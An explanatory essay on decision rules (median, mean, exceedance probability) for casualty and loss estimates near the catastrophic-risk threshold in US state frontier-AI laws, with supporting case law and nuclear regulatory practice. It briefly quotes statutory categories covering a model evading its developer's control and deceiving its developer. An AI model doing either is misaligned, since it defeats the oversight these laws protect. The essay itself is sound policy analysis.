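# Decision rules for casualty and loss estimates that straddle a statutory threshold

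## The statutory line and the estimates that fall on both sides of it

California, New York and Illinois each have a law on frontier AI models, the general-purpose systems that take the most computing power to train. All three laws require the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The legislatures set the statutory line for that term at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than one billion dollars in property damage, from a single incident. Suppose an assessor estimates the harm from a hypothetical incident, scenario A. If the incident happened, the assessor's median estimate is 20 people killed or seriously injured, with a 90 percent probability that the number would be between 2 and 200. The line of 50 falls inside that range, and the definition doesn't specify which point in the range to compare with it,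 so it is unclear whether the developer's framework must address scenario A.

### The definition in the three states

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known by its bill number, SB 53. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer, by building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model, will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. One is the death of, or serious injury to, "more than 50 people"; the other is more than one billion dollars in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm has to arise from a "single incident" in which the model does at least one of these things:

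- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or, had a human done it, to murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute also excludes risks that come from information anyone could find in much the same form outside a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model), from lawful federal government activity, or from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the risk.

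Deaths and serious injuries count toward one total, here called casualties, so 11 deaths and 40 serious injuries together cross the threshold. Casualties and property damage are alternative tests and cannot be combined, so an event with 45 casualties and $900 million in damage meets neither. An assessor also cannot add separate incidents together. None of the three laws includes "serious injury" among its defined terms, so two assessors who define it differently will produce different casualty figures for the same event, even with no uncertainty about what happened. Property includes intangible property. In New York, according to the bill text from the New York State Senate, a fall in the value of equity does not count, so an assessor estimating the damage from a cyberattack there leaves out any fall in the victims' share prices.

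New York and Illinois use nearly the same words as California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* calls Illinois's definition "virtually identical" to the other two, and the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) supports this. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used a "critical harm" test, which began at 100 dead or seriously injured people or $1 billion in damages, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*. The amended version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, replaced that test with California's. The legislature thus lowered the number from 100 to 50 but still did not specify which statistic of an estimate should be compared with it.

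### What turns on being in scope

A scenario is in scope when the developer must treat it as a catastrophic risk. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

For an in-scope scenario, such a company's framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to identify capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", the mitigations it applies, how it reviews both before deploying a model, and how it uses outside parties to check them. The company must then follow its framework, including any decision rule in it for uncertain estimates. In New York, the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that violates its own framework, up to $1 million for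 a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

When a large developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. It must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from its own internal use of its models, every three months unless it follows another reasonable schedule. All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. If a developer announced that scenario A was not a catastrophic risk because the middle estimate was 20, but left out that the same estimate went as high as 200, it might well have to rely on that exception. A written rule, chosen beforehand and applied to every scenario, would support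 its case better than a judgment made at the time.

Illinois goes further than the other two by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) describes this as the first such mandate in the United States. The auditor gets access to unredacted material and reports whether the developer has substantially complied, where and why it deviated, and how the audit reached its findings. An auditor who finds scenario A missing from the framework needs a rule for deciding whether the omission is a deviation, and will have to supply one if the developer never recorded its own.

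| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | SB 315 |
| In effect from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Framework duty from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| Annual outside audit | none | none | from January 1, 2028 |

### The state of the law in December 2026

Legislative activity in 2026 has not replaced the definition. The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none on May 27, and the bill history in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists no House amendment, so the Senate's wording went to the governor unchanged. In New York, the proposed "RAISE Act 2.0", which is still a bill, would impose daily fines and require annual outside safety audits, as PYMNTS reports in *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

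New York's new office within the Department of Financial Services has opened a registration portal, and large developers must register by January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the department's guidance makes internal-use summaries due within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. That deadline does not settle how an assessor should treat a range that straddles the threshold. New York is more likely than California to settle this by regulation because, according to Cooley, its regulator has broad rulemaking power and the California agency has no similar grant. California's law does provide for an annual review of the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", starting by January 1, 2027, but the review does not cover "catastrophic risk".

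Congress could still override the state laws but has not done so. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, wrote on December 2 that states were acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation". The main federal attempts against state AI laws have been an executive order of December 2025, a White House legislative framework and a policy statement proposed by the Federal Trade Commission, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The bill to watch is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which are the subjects of the three state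 laws. Trahan has since been rewriting it, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would preempt only less stringent state laws. An assessor working in December 2026 should use the three state definitions as they stand.

### A number without a statistic

The definition does not use the words "expected", "average", "probable" or "worst-case", and it gives no percentage or confidence level. "Foreseeable" and "material" describe the risk and may affect how the whole definition is read, but neither word identifies a point on a range of casualties.

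Other thresholds in the same laws do not cause this problem. A company can count the operations in a training run, or at least calculate them from its hardware logs, and compare the total with "more than 10^26". It can also compare the revenue in last year's accounts with "in excess of $500 million". "More than 50 people" would also be simple to apply to an incident that had already happened, because someone could count the casualties. But a framework deals with incidents that have not happened, so the assessor has a range of possible figures to compare with a single threshold. The assessor must first reduce that range to one number, and there are several respectable ways to do that.

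### Scenario A in statistical terms

For scenario A, the assessor has a severity estimate, which is a probability distribution for the harm the incident would do if it happened. This estimate does not include the chance that the incident happens, so two incidents can have the same severity estimate even if one is a thousand times more likely than the other.

A percentile is the value that the outcome stays below with a stated probability. In scenario A, the 5th percentile is 2 casualties, the 50th percentile, or median, is 20, and the 95th is 200. The assessor therefore sees a one-in-twenty chance of fewer than 2 casualties and the same chance of more than 200. The 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of a 90 percent interval. The 95th also serves as the upper bound, but the worst imaginable case is higher and may have no clear limit.

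Going beyond these points requires the shape of the whole distribution, and scenario A uses a lognormal one. A quantity is lognormal when its logarithm follows a bell-shaped normal curve. Uncertainty is then multiplicative, so the quantity is as likely to fall below a tenth of its median as above ten times its median, and the upper tail is long.

The spread of a lognormal estimate comes down to one parameter, σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the harm. The 95th percentile of a normal curve lies 1.645 standard deviations above its centre, which gives, for scenario A,

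σ = ln(200 / 20) / 1.645 ≈ 1.40.

The mean, or expected harm, is the probability-weighted average of all possible outcomes. For a lognormal estimate it equals the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), which for scenario A is 20 × 2.66, or about 53 casualties. The mean is higher than the median because outcomes in the hundreds raise it far more than outcomes near zero lower it. In scenario A, there is about a three-in-four chance that casualties will fall below the mean.

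The exceedance probability is the probability that the harm is greater than the line. Writing Φ for the cumulative probability of the standard normal curve,

P(harm > 50) = 1 − Φ( ln(50 / 20) / σ ) = 1 − Φ(0.65) ≈ 0.26.

If the incident happened, there would be roughly a one in four chance of more than 50 casualties. Casualties come in whole numbers and a lognormal curve is smooth, but calculating the chance from 51 instead of 50 lowers it by only about half a percentage point. Under the same estimate, the chance of meeting New York's earlier test of 100 or more people would have been about one in eight.

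The assessor's estimate has a lower bound of 2 and a median of 20, both under the line, a mean of 53, just over it, and an upper bound of 200, four times the line. All four figures correctly describe the same estimate. The exceedance probability of 26 percent cannot be compared with a count of people. To use it, the assessor also needs a trigger probability at or above which the scenario counts as in scope, and the laws do not provide that either.

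### Chance and ignorance

Some of the width of an interval like 2 to 200 may come from chance. Incidents of the same kind would do different amounts of harm depending on factors such as how many people were nearby or how fast the emergency services arrived. The rest comes from ignorance about the kind of incident itself, such as how much help the model gives or how well existing defences work. Statisticians often call these aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. A severity estimate usually mixes them, and readers cannot tell the proportions from the interval alone.

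If all the spread in scenario A's estimate came from chance, the assessor would know that about 256 of every thousand such incidents would pass the statutory line, and further research would not change that. If it all came from ignorance, every such incident would do about the same harm, but the assessor would not know how much. Either all of them would pass the line, with 26 percent probability, or none would, and a good enough study could settle which.

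In real estimates, the spread comes from both chance and ignorance. If each supplied half the variance of the logarithm, the assessor would put the median between about 4 and 102 casualties, with 90 percent probability. If the median were at the low end, fewer than 1 percent of incidents would cross the line; at the high end, about 76 percent would. The overall probability of crossing it is still 26 percent. An assessor who reports only that figure leaves out information that would help someone decide whether to act now or look for more evidence first. Recording how much of the spread came from each cause takes little effort.

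### Five scenarios

Comparing decision rules requires more than one case, so this section uses the five invented scenarios below. They have labels but no story about a weapon or an attack, because only the numbers matter for choosing a rule. Each is a lognormal estimate of severity, given that the incident happens, with a 90 percent interval.

| Scenario | Median | 90% interval | σ | Straddles the line? |
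|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 casualties | 2 to 200 | 1.40 | yes |
| B | 80 casualties | 40 to 160 | 0.42 | yes |
| C | 5 casualties | 0.05 to 500 | 2.80 | yes |
| D | 20 casualties | 10 to 40 | 0.42 | no |
| E | $600 million | $200 million to $1.8 billion | 0.67 | yes |

An estimate straddles the line when its interval starts below the line and ends above it. Scenario D is the only one of the five that does not straddle, because its interval ends at 40, below the line. It has the same median as scenario A, so a rule based only on the median would treat A and D the same, though the assessor is far surer about D. Unlike A's median, scenario B's is well above the line, and only the bottom of its interval falls below. Scenario E concerns property loss, for which the line is $1 billion.

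The low end of scenario C's interval, a twentieth of a casualty, means that nobody is hurt. A lognormal curve never reaches zero, so it is sensible to read any value under one half as no casualties, which gives scenario C about a one in five chance of none. Scenario C has the lowest median of the four casualty scenarios and the highest upper bound. An estimate like this mostly reflects how little the assessor knows, and the rules differ greatly in how they treat that uncertainty.

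## What the wording of a statute says about uncertain estimates

An assessor deciding whether scenario A belongs in a framework should start with the wording of the definition. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a model "will materially contribute" to harm above the threshold. A lawyer could read those words in at least three ways, which give different answers for the same estimate.

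### Three readings

On the expected-outcome reading, a scenario counts only if the assessor expects an outcome above the threshold. Whether scenario A counts depends on whether "expects" refers to the median, which is 20 casualties, or the mean, which is 53.

The material-chance reading counts a scenario if the harm has a material chance of exceeding the threshold, even when a smaller outcome is more likely. An assessor who considers scenario A's 26 percent exceedance probability material would count the scenario.

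Under the any-chance reading, a scenario counts if someone could foresee the harm exceeding the threshold, however unlikely that is. Scenario A therefore counts, and so does scenario D, which has the same median as A but only about a 1.5 percent chance of more than 50 casualties.

Although a legislature that picks a number may well have meant people to compare it with their best estimate, the expected-outcome reading can exclude very deadly incidents once the assessor includes the chance that the incident happens at all. Suppose an incident would kill 1,000 people and has a one in a hundred chance of happening. The expected number of deaths is 10, which is below the threshold, so a law about catastrophic risk would not cover it. At the same probability, scenario A's expected casualties fall from 53 to about 0.5. A defender of this reading could calculate the expected harm on the assumption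 that the incident happens, as the severity estimates do. But the definition contains no such assumption, and adding it removes most of the meaning of the word "risk".

The any-chance reading makes the word "material" redundant, and courts usually try to give every word in a statute some effect. It also leaves the definition without a practical boundary, because a lognormal estimate always gives some probability to more than 50 casualties, and so every scenario with such an estimate would qualify. The reading is also hard to reconcile with the findings that open SB 53, reproduced by AGORA, in which the California Legislature wrote that policy should balance the technology's benefits against "the potential for material risks".

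### The argument for a material chance

The argument for the material-chance reading has five steps.

1. The number is part of the description of the outcome. "More than 50 people" comes after "risk that", in the clause about what the model might contribute to.
2. "Foreseeable and material" describe the risk. Neither word describes the people or the dollars.
3. A risk that something will happen is a chance of it happening, and people use the word for things they think will probably not happen. A surgeon who warns of a material risk of a stroke does not expect the patient to have one.
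4. The test is therefore whether the chance of an outcome above the line is foreseeable and material.
5. A median below 50 shows only that this chance is less than one half if the incident happens. A chance of less than one half can still be material.

A median below 50 therefore does not by itself exclude a scenario, but a scenario with a low median is not automatically in scope. An assessor could reasonably include A and leave out D.

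Other parts of SB 53 support the second and third steps. The statute defines a "critical safety incident" to include harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", so a catastrophic risk exists before any harm occurs and may never cause any. The same definition covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Here "materially" describes a change in the amount of risk, which suggests that the drafters thought materiality depends on how much risk there is.

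Like California, New York quantified the harm but not the risk. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes the version that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, which required developers to test whether a model created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Hochul objected in her signing memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended definition doesn't contain a probability either.

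The fifth step is the easiest to attack, because this text does not define "material". The word might mean more than negligible, or substantial, or important enough to affect a sensible person's decision. Under the last meaning, the size of the harm matters as well as its chance, so a 5 percent chance of 10,000 deaths could be material even if a 5 percent chance of 51 deaths is not. A 26 percent chance would be difficult to call immaterial under any of these meanings. The hard cases have much lower probabilities, and the statute does not set a trigger probability.

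The risk in the definition also includes the chance that the incident happens, which a severity estimate leaves out. If scenario A's incident has a one in a hundred chance of happening, the overall chance of more than 50 casualties is about one in 400. An assessor who applies a trigger probability to the severity estimate alone assumes that the incident is likely enough to matter, and should record that assumption.

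### Testing the argument against the rest of the text

When a statute refers to a risk that a model *will* contribute to more than 50 casualties, "will" describes the event whose chance is in question. Someone defending the expected-outcome reading would point out that "will" sounds firmer than "might", but the word doesn't imply that the event is expected. For example, a forecaster who gives a 20 percent chance that it will rain tomorrow isn't predicting rain.

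"Materially contribute" concerns the causal link between the model and the harm, so the assessor has to make two separate judgments of materiality. A scenario is outside the definition if the model adds almost nothing to it, even if the exceedance probability is high, or if that probability is trivial, even if the model is essential.

The phrase also affects what the assessor should estimate. Suppose that attackers would cause 45 casualties without a model and 60 with one. The model adds 15, but the definition requires a material contribution to an outcome of more than 50, and the outcome is 60. On the plain wording, the severity estimate should cover the whole incident, and the assessor should judge separately whether the model's contribution was material. A company could argue for counting only the added casualties, which would require a different and probably much lower severity estimate.

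The duty to set thresholds is looser than the definition, because it concerns capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk. The definition of "catastrophic risk" still includes "material", so this wording doesn't support the any-chance reading, even though almost any capability could pose a risk of some kind. The duty covers a capability that might, for all the developer knows, create a material chance of harm above the line.

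That wording suits an estimate that is wide because of ignorance, which may partly explain the width of scenario A's estimate. Better evidence could move the exceedance probability a long way in either direction, so the developer doesn't yet know whether the chance is material, but it could be. On this view, the threshold duty covers scenario A now, and a later study might remove it. SB 53 also allows "multiple-tiered thresholds", so a developer could have one tier for scenarios that need more study and another for scenarios it has already judged material. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two states require identical frameworks, so the same analysis should work in New York.

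### "Assure": the summer flounder cases

Federal judges have dealt with a similar problem in disputes over summer flounder, a flatfish caught off the Atlantic coast. Each year federal officials set a catch quota to keep the fishing mortality rate, a measure of how fast fishing depletes the stock, within a target. For 1994 the target was 0.53, and the regulations called for a quota that would "assure" that the rate did not exceed it. The right quota depended on how many young fish would join the stock that year, which nobody knew. Agency staff gave the responsible committee three estimates of that number: the geometric mean of the previous five years, and the figures one standard deviation above and below it.

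The committee used the low figure, which gave a quota of about 16 million pounds. That was 28 percent more than the year before and had an 81 percent chance of staying within the target. The geometric mean would have given a quota of about 19 million pounds, with a 59 percent chance. A coalition of commercial fishers sued. The trial judge ordered the higher quota, reasoning that the law required the "best scientific information available" and that only the central estimate qualified.

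In *Fishermen's Dock Cooperative v. Brown*, Phillips (1996), writing for the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, reversed that decision. In his view, the science was the whole probability curve, and it did not determine which point on the curve officials had to use. He read "assure" to mean a "fairly high level of confidence" rather than certainty, because certainty might require something close to shutting the fishery, and the statute also called for an "optimum yield" for the industry. How high the level should be was a policy choice for the officials, who had rejected 90 and 95 percent as too heavy a short-term burden on the industry.

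The officials gave four reasons for caution:

- most of the stock was very young, so a mistake about new fish would have a large effect;
- a lower quota had a better chance of meeting the target;
- the estimate of the stock rested on optimistic assumptions, for example that fishers reported every landing;
- the target would become much stricter in 1996, and a mistake in 1994 would make that cut more painful.

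Phillips accepted that these reasons did not justify 81 percent in particular. The committee seems to have settled on it largely because one standard deviation was already under discussion. But 59 percent would also have been arbitrary in that sense, and Phillips considered some arbitrariness unavoidable when officials choose under uncertainty.

The geometric mean of a lognormal quantity is its median, so the trial judge had in effect tried to impose a median rule. Caution means using a low estimate for fish stocks but a high one for casualties. In scenario A, the figure one standard deviation above the median on the logarithmic scale is about 80 casualties, which is above the threshold.

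The dispute over summer flounder continued for years after this ruling. The National Marine Fisheries Service did not amend its process for setting the quota until late 2001, according to the National Academies' *Science and Its Role in the National Marine Fisheries Service* (2002). Before then, environmental groups had challenged the 1999 quota as too high. By 1999 the target rate had fallen to 0.24, and the agency had three figures to consider.

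| Quota for 1999 | Chance of meeting the target | Who proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| 14.645 million pounds | 50% | the monitoring committee |
| 18.52 million pounds | 18% at most | the Service |
| 20.20 million pounds | 3% | the regional fishery council |

The Service adopted its own figure, which Edwards (2000) struck down for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Daley*. He adopted the "fairly high level of confidence" standard from the 1994 case, which the government's lawyer had conceded, and held that it required "at the very least" a 50 percent chance of meeting the target. The statute does not contain that percentage. Edwards drew it from the word "assure" in the regulations, the phrase "prevent overfishing" in the statute, and the requirement that a quota be "consistent with" the fishery's management plan. He also noted that the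 Service had itself used a 50 percent standard for tuna, swordfish and sharks. He did not hold that 50 percent would always be enough.

The Service also argued that two other measures made up for the low figure. One was a minimum mesh size for nets, though the Service admitted that nobody had yet analysed its benefits. The other was a recommendation that states reserve part of the commercial quota for accidental catch. The Service had first planned to make this compulsory, then made it voluntary without recalculating anything, and the 18 percent figure already included some of the benefit. Edwards gave neither measure any credit. An assessor can apply the same test to a developer who claims that safeguards reduce scenario A's exceedance probability from 26 percent to a negligible level. The developer should show the calculation, without counting any safeguard that the original estimate already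 included.

Requiring at least a 50 percent chance of staying within a limit is the same as requiring the median to be within it. Scenario A would pass, with a 74 percent chance of staying at or below 50 casualties. A developer who cited *Daley* to leave the scenario out of an assessment would be misusing the case, because Edwards was setting the least protection that officials may give when the law orders them to prevent a harm. He had no reason to consider how small a chance of harm is too small to assess.

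Edwards decided *Daley* by applying the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. That doesn't obviously weaken *Daley*, since the Service lost even with deference. Phillips's 1996 opinion did not rely on *Chevron*, and judges in later cases, including *Ace Lobster Co. v. Evans*, have cited it.

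### "Likely": the right whale case

The same Washington court ruled against erring on the side of caution under a statute with different wording. The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to ensure that their actions are "not likely to jeopardize" a protected species. The Service had to assess how the federal lobster and Jonah crab fisheries affected the North Atlantic right whale, of which it counted only 368. From 2010 to 2018, records showed two deaths or serious injuries from entanglement in gear known to come from the United States. But most entanglements could not be traced to a country, and the Service believed most deaths went unseen.

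The Service attributed half of the deaths of unknown origin and half of the undocumented deaths to American fisheries. With these and other assumptions, it estimated that the federal fisheries killed about 46 whales a decade. It said it generally chose values that implied higher risk, to give the species the "benefit of the doubt". It acknowledged that its population model "very likely" overestimated the chance of decline.

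Ginsburg (2023), in *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service*, held that "likely" means more likely than not, and that the Service can't determine what is likely by assuming the worst. The statute's history supported him. Before 1979 the Endangered Species Act flatly prohibited agencies from jeopardizing a species. Under that version, the Supreme Court had protected a small fish by stopping a dam that had already cost $100 million. Congress then changed the wording so that agency actions had to be "not likely" to jeopardize a species. Ginsburg contrasted this with the Clean Air Act, which requires "an adequate margin of safety" in air quality standards. He reasoned that Congress would have written something similar if it had wanted precaution for whales.

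The opinion also deals with cases where an agency cannot attach even rough probabilities to the outcomes. The Service's own rules limited it to effects that were "reasonably certain" to occur, so Ginsburg concluded that the Service had to disregard an effect it could not predict. This conclusion does not justify disregarding scenario C, whose interval runs from zero to 500 casualties, because SB 53's definition has no "reasonably certain" requirement. The opinion also gives no reason to drop a scenario merely because the estimate is poor.

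The court set aside the Service's assessment for the two fisheries but left its new rule on fishing gear in force while the agency reconsidered. Commentators expected the decision to have wider effects. *Turning Tides*, a law review article, says it limits how far such assessments can protect endangered species. Greenberg Traurig's *The Endangered Species Act and the Precautionary Principle* says in its subtitle that the decision "has legs".

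### What carries over to SB 53

The three decisions differ because the judges had to apply different words. "Assure" and "prevent" required officials to be fairly confident that the harm would not happen, so a cautious estimate was lawful and an 18 percent chance of success was not. "Likely" required a prediction, so a deliberately cautious estimate was unlawful.

"Foreseeable and material" belongs with neither group. The California Legislature did not write "likely", which counts against a more-likely-than-not test and therefore against a median rule. It also did not write "margin of safety" or anything close to it, which counts against the any-chance reading. The material-chance reading fits between the two. However, this argument relies on words the Legislature left out, and a court could find other reasons to decide differently.

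An assessor who wants to be careful about scenario A should keep the severity estimate neutral and apply the caution openly in the decision rule. Raising the median from 20 to 40 to be safe would hide a policy choice in a figure that others will take for a forecast. In the whale case, Ginsburg objected to building pessimism into the estimate, where a reader could no longer tell what the agency thought was likely. In the 1994 flounder case, the committee also used a low estimate, but it published the chance of success that its choice produced, and nobody disputed that number.

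The comparison has limits. The fisheries and species statutes bind government agencies, and a court reviews what the agency did. SB 53 requires private companies to describe their own approach, publish it and follow it. Nobody has to approve a developer's choice of probability the way a court approved 81 percent. A dispute would more likely concern whether the company followed its framework or misled the public about a risk. State courts interpreting state law also don't have to follow these federal decisions about federal statutes. The flounder officials had years of catch data and probabilities that both sides accepted, which no assessor of hypothetical AI incidents has.

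Despite these differences, a developer's framework resembles the regulations in the two flounder cases in one respect. The government itself wrote "assure" into those regulations and then had to comply with them, just as a company must comply with whatever framework it publishes. If a framework promises to "prevent" or "ensure against" catastrophic harm, an auditor may reasonably expect a high level of confidence that the harm will not occur. A promise to act on risks that are "likely" would commit the company to much less, and might not cover scenario A at all. Assessors should therefore read the verbs and adjectives in the framework as closely as those in the statute.

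### Guidance from the states

New York's new oversight office, DIGIT, could make a rule for uncertain estimates, but the guidance described by National Law Review and by Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) is procedural, covering registration, filing dates and incident reports. Neither account mentions such a rule or a definition of "material".

The guidance includes a standard of evidence for incidents that may already have happened. A developer has 72 hours to report after it determines that a critical safety incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one did. Neither account describes a comparable standard for incidents that have not happened, which are the ones a framework must address.

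Two other New York bodies may form a view before DIGIT makes any rule. Infobae reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. On November 17, 2026, the state attorney general announced a unit that will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Staff at either could find a framework that leaves out a scenario like A and ask the company to explain.

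California's statute gives its Office of Emergency Services a narrower role. The office runs the reporting channels, reviews incident reports and, from 2027, publishes an anonymized summary each year. It may also designate federal rules that developers can follow in place of the state's incident reporting requirements. The statute does not direct the office to interpret "catastrophic risk".

An assessor in California or Illinois should check for new agency guidance when the assessment begins. If the guidance doesn't cover uncertain estimates, the assessor has to choose a reading and record why. For scenario A, the record could state that the assessment uses the material-chance reading, that the exceedance probability is 26 percent if the incident happens, and that the median of 20 was not treated as a reason to leave the scenario out.

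## Deciding by the median or the mean

An assessor can reduce a severity estimate to its median or its mean, and treat the scenario as in scope if that number is above the statutory threshold. Scenario A has a median of 20 casualties and a mean of about 53, so the median rule leaves it out and the mean rule includes it. Both figures assume that the incident happens.

### Calculating the mean

The mean of a lognormal estimate is its median multiplied by e^(σ²/2). An assessor can calculate the mean from the median and the upper bound, as for scenario A. For scenario C, σ = ln(500 / 5) / 1.645 ≈ 2.80, so the multiplier is e^3.92 ≈ 50.4 and the mean is 5 × 50.4 ≈ 252 casualties.

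The multiplier depends only on the width of the estimate, and it grows quickly because the formula squares σ. Scenario C has twice the σ of scenario A, and its multiplier is about 19 times as large.

| Scenario | Median | Multiplier | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 casualties | 2.66 | 53 casualties |
| B | 80 casualties | 1.09 | 87 casualties |
| C | 5 casualties | 50.4 | 252 casualties |
| D | 20 casualties | 1.09 | 22 casualties |
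| E | $600 million | 1.25 | $750 million |

The rules disagree about A and C, which are the two widest estimates.

The formula works only for lognormal estimates. For other distributions, the assessor can have a computer draw many values and average them. A lognormal estimate always has a mean above its median, so the mean rule includes every lognormal scenario that the median rule includes. In other distributions, the mean can be below the median. If an incident has a 60 percent chance of seriously injuring 60 people and a 40 percent chance of injuring nobody, the median is 60 and the mean is 36.

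### Reasons to use the median

The median is stable when the upper bound changes. If the assessor lowered scenario A's upper bound from 200 to 180 and kept the median at 20, the mean would fall to about 49 and the scenario would drop out of scope under the mean rule. If the assessor raised the upper bound to 400, the mean would be about 105. The median rule doesn't require people to defend an upper bound of 200 over one of 180, which few could do.

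The median is also easier to get from an expert. The assessor can ask for the number that casualties are equally likely to exceed or fall below. To give a mean, the expert would have to weight every outcome by its probability, including outcomes nobody has seen. When several experts answer, one extreme answer also affects the median less than the mean. If three experts say 10, 20 and 30, the median and the mean are both 20. If the third says 3,000 instead, the median is still 20 but the mean is 1,010. That stability is useful if the third expert made a mistake, but not if they noticed something the others missed.

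An assessor can err by leaving out a scenario whose harm would have crossed the threshold or by including one whose harm would have stayed below it. The median rule always gives the answer more likely to be right. Leaving out scenario A, for example, has a 74 percent chance of being right if the incident happens. The median rule is therefore the best policy if both mistakes are equally bad.

### What the median leaves out

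Under a law about catastrophes, wrongly omitting a scenario is probably worse than needlessly including one. A developer that includes a scenario needlessly has to do some extra analysis and add some pages to its framework. If it wrongly omits one, it may have no capability threshold and no mitigation for an incident that kills hundreds of people. For scenario A, including it is the better choice if a wrong omission is more than about 2.9 times as bad as a needless inclusion.

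The median also does not depend on how bad the upper half of the distribution is. Suppose an incident has a 51 percent chance of harming nobody and a 49 percent chance of killing 10,000 people. The median is zero, and it would still be zero if the 10,000 became a million.

The statutory wording also counts against the median rule, because the legislatures did not require the harm to be "likely". A median is easy to work with, which is a good reason to record it but not to let it decide the framework's scope.

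### Mean estimates in nuclear regulation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long compared uncertain estimates with numerical guidelines, and it mostly uses the mean. A nuclear plant operator that wants to change something its licence depends on can support the request with a probabilistic risk assessment, which models possible accidents and how often they would happen. Two of the results are the core damage frequency and the large early release frequency, which is the rate of accidents in which a large amount of radioactive material escapes early on.

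The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), also known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, gives the guidelines for these results. They are 10⁻⁴ per reactor year for core damage, or once in 10,000 years of operating one reactor, and 10⁻⁵ for large early releases. The NRC will consider a change that adds less than 10⁻⁶ to the core damage frequency even if the plant's total has not been calculated. If the change adds between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, the operator must reasonably show that the total is below 10⁻⁴. The NRC would not normally consider a larger increase. The corresponding figures for large early releases are ten times lower.

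NRC staff considered other statistics before settling on the mean. Callan (1997), in *Final Regulatory Guidance on Risk-Informed Regulation*, a paper asking the commissioners to approve the staff's approach, compared three options:

- compare the mean with the guideline;
- find the percentile at which the guideline falls, and treat it as the degree of confidence that the plant meets the guideline;
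- compare the mean with one goal and the 95th percentile with a second, higher goal.

Callan found no clear theoretical advantage in using the mean, the median or a high percentile. Each discards part of the distribution, and both the mean and the high percentiles are sensitive to the tails, whose form is "to some extent arbitrary". His main reason for using the mean was historical. The staff had set the guidelines with the commission's Safety Goals in mind, and the commission had intended those goals to be compared with means. This reason does not apply to the AI laws, because the state legislatures did not say which statistic to compare with the threshold of 50.

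Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017) make a more general argument in a later NRC guide, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855). They point out that the mean depends on the whole distribution and so reflects some of its uncertainty, while the median is only the middle value and contains "less information". They add that the mean is still a summary and cannot replace the distribution.

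According to Callan, the mean in a typical nuclear assessment fell between the 70th and 80th percentiles. The mean of a lognormal estimate lies at the percentile Φ(σ/2), which is the 76th for scenario A and the 92nd for scenario C. Scenario A's estimate therefore resembles those for which NRC staff thought the mean would work, while scenario C's is much wider.

### Results close to a guideline

NRC staff review a mean just below the guideline more rigorously than one far below it. Drouin and colleagues describe four bands, with review becoming more demanding as the result rises.

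| Mean result | Response of NRC staff |
|---|---|
| About a tenth of the guideline or less | generally accept a qualitative argument that uncertainty does not affect the decision; generally no audit |
| Within about a factor of ten, but not close | look harder at the findings of peer reviewers; audit unlikely |
| Slightly below or slightly above | expect a quantitative treatment of uncertainty and measures to compensate for the risk; audit likely |
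| Clearly above | typically refuse, unless the change lowers the plant's overall risk |

The mean decides the band. If it falls in the second band and the 95th percentile in the third, the staff use the second.

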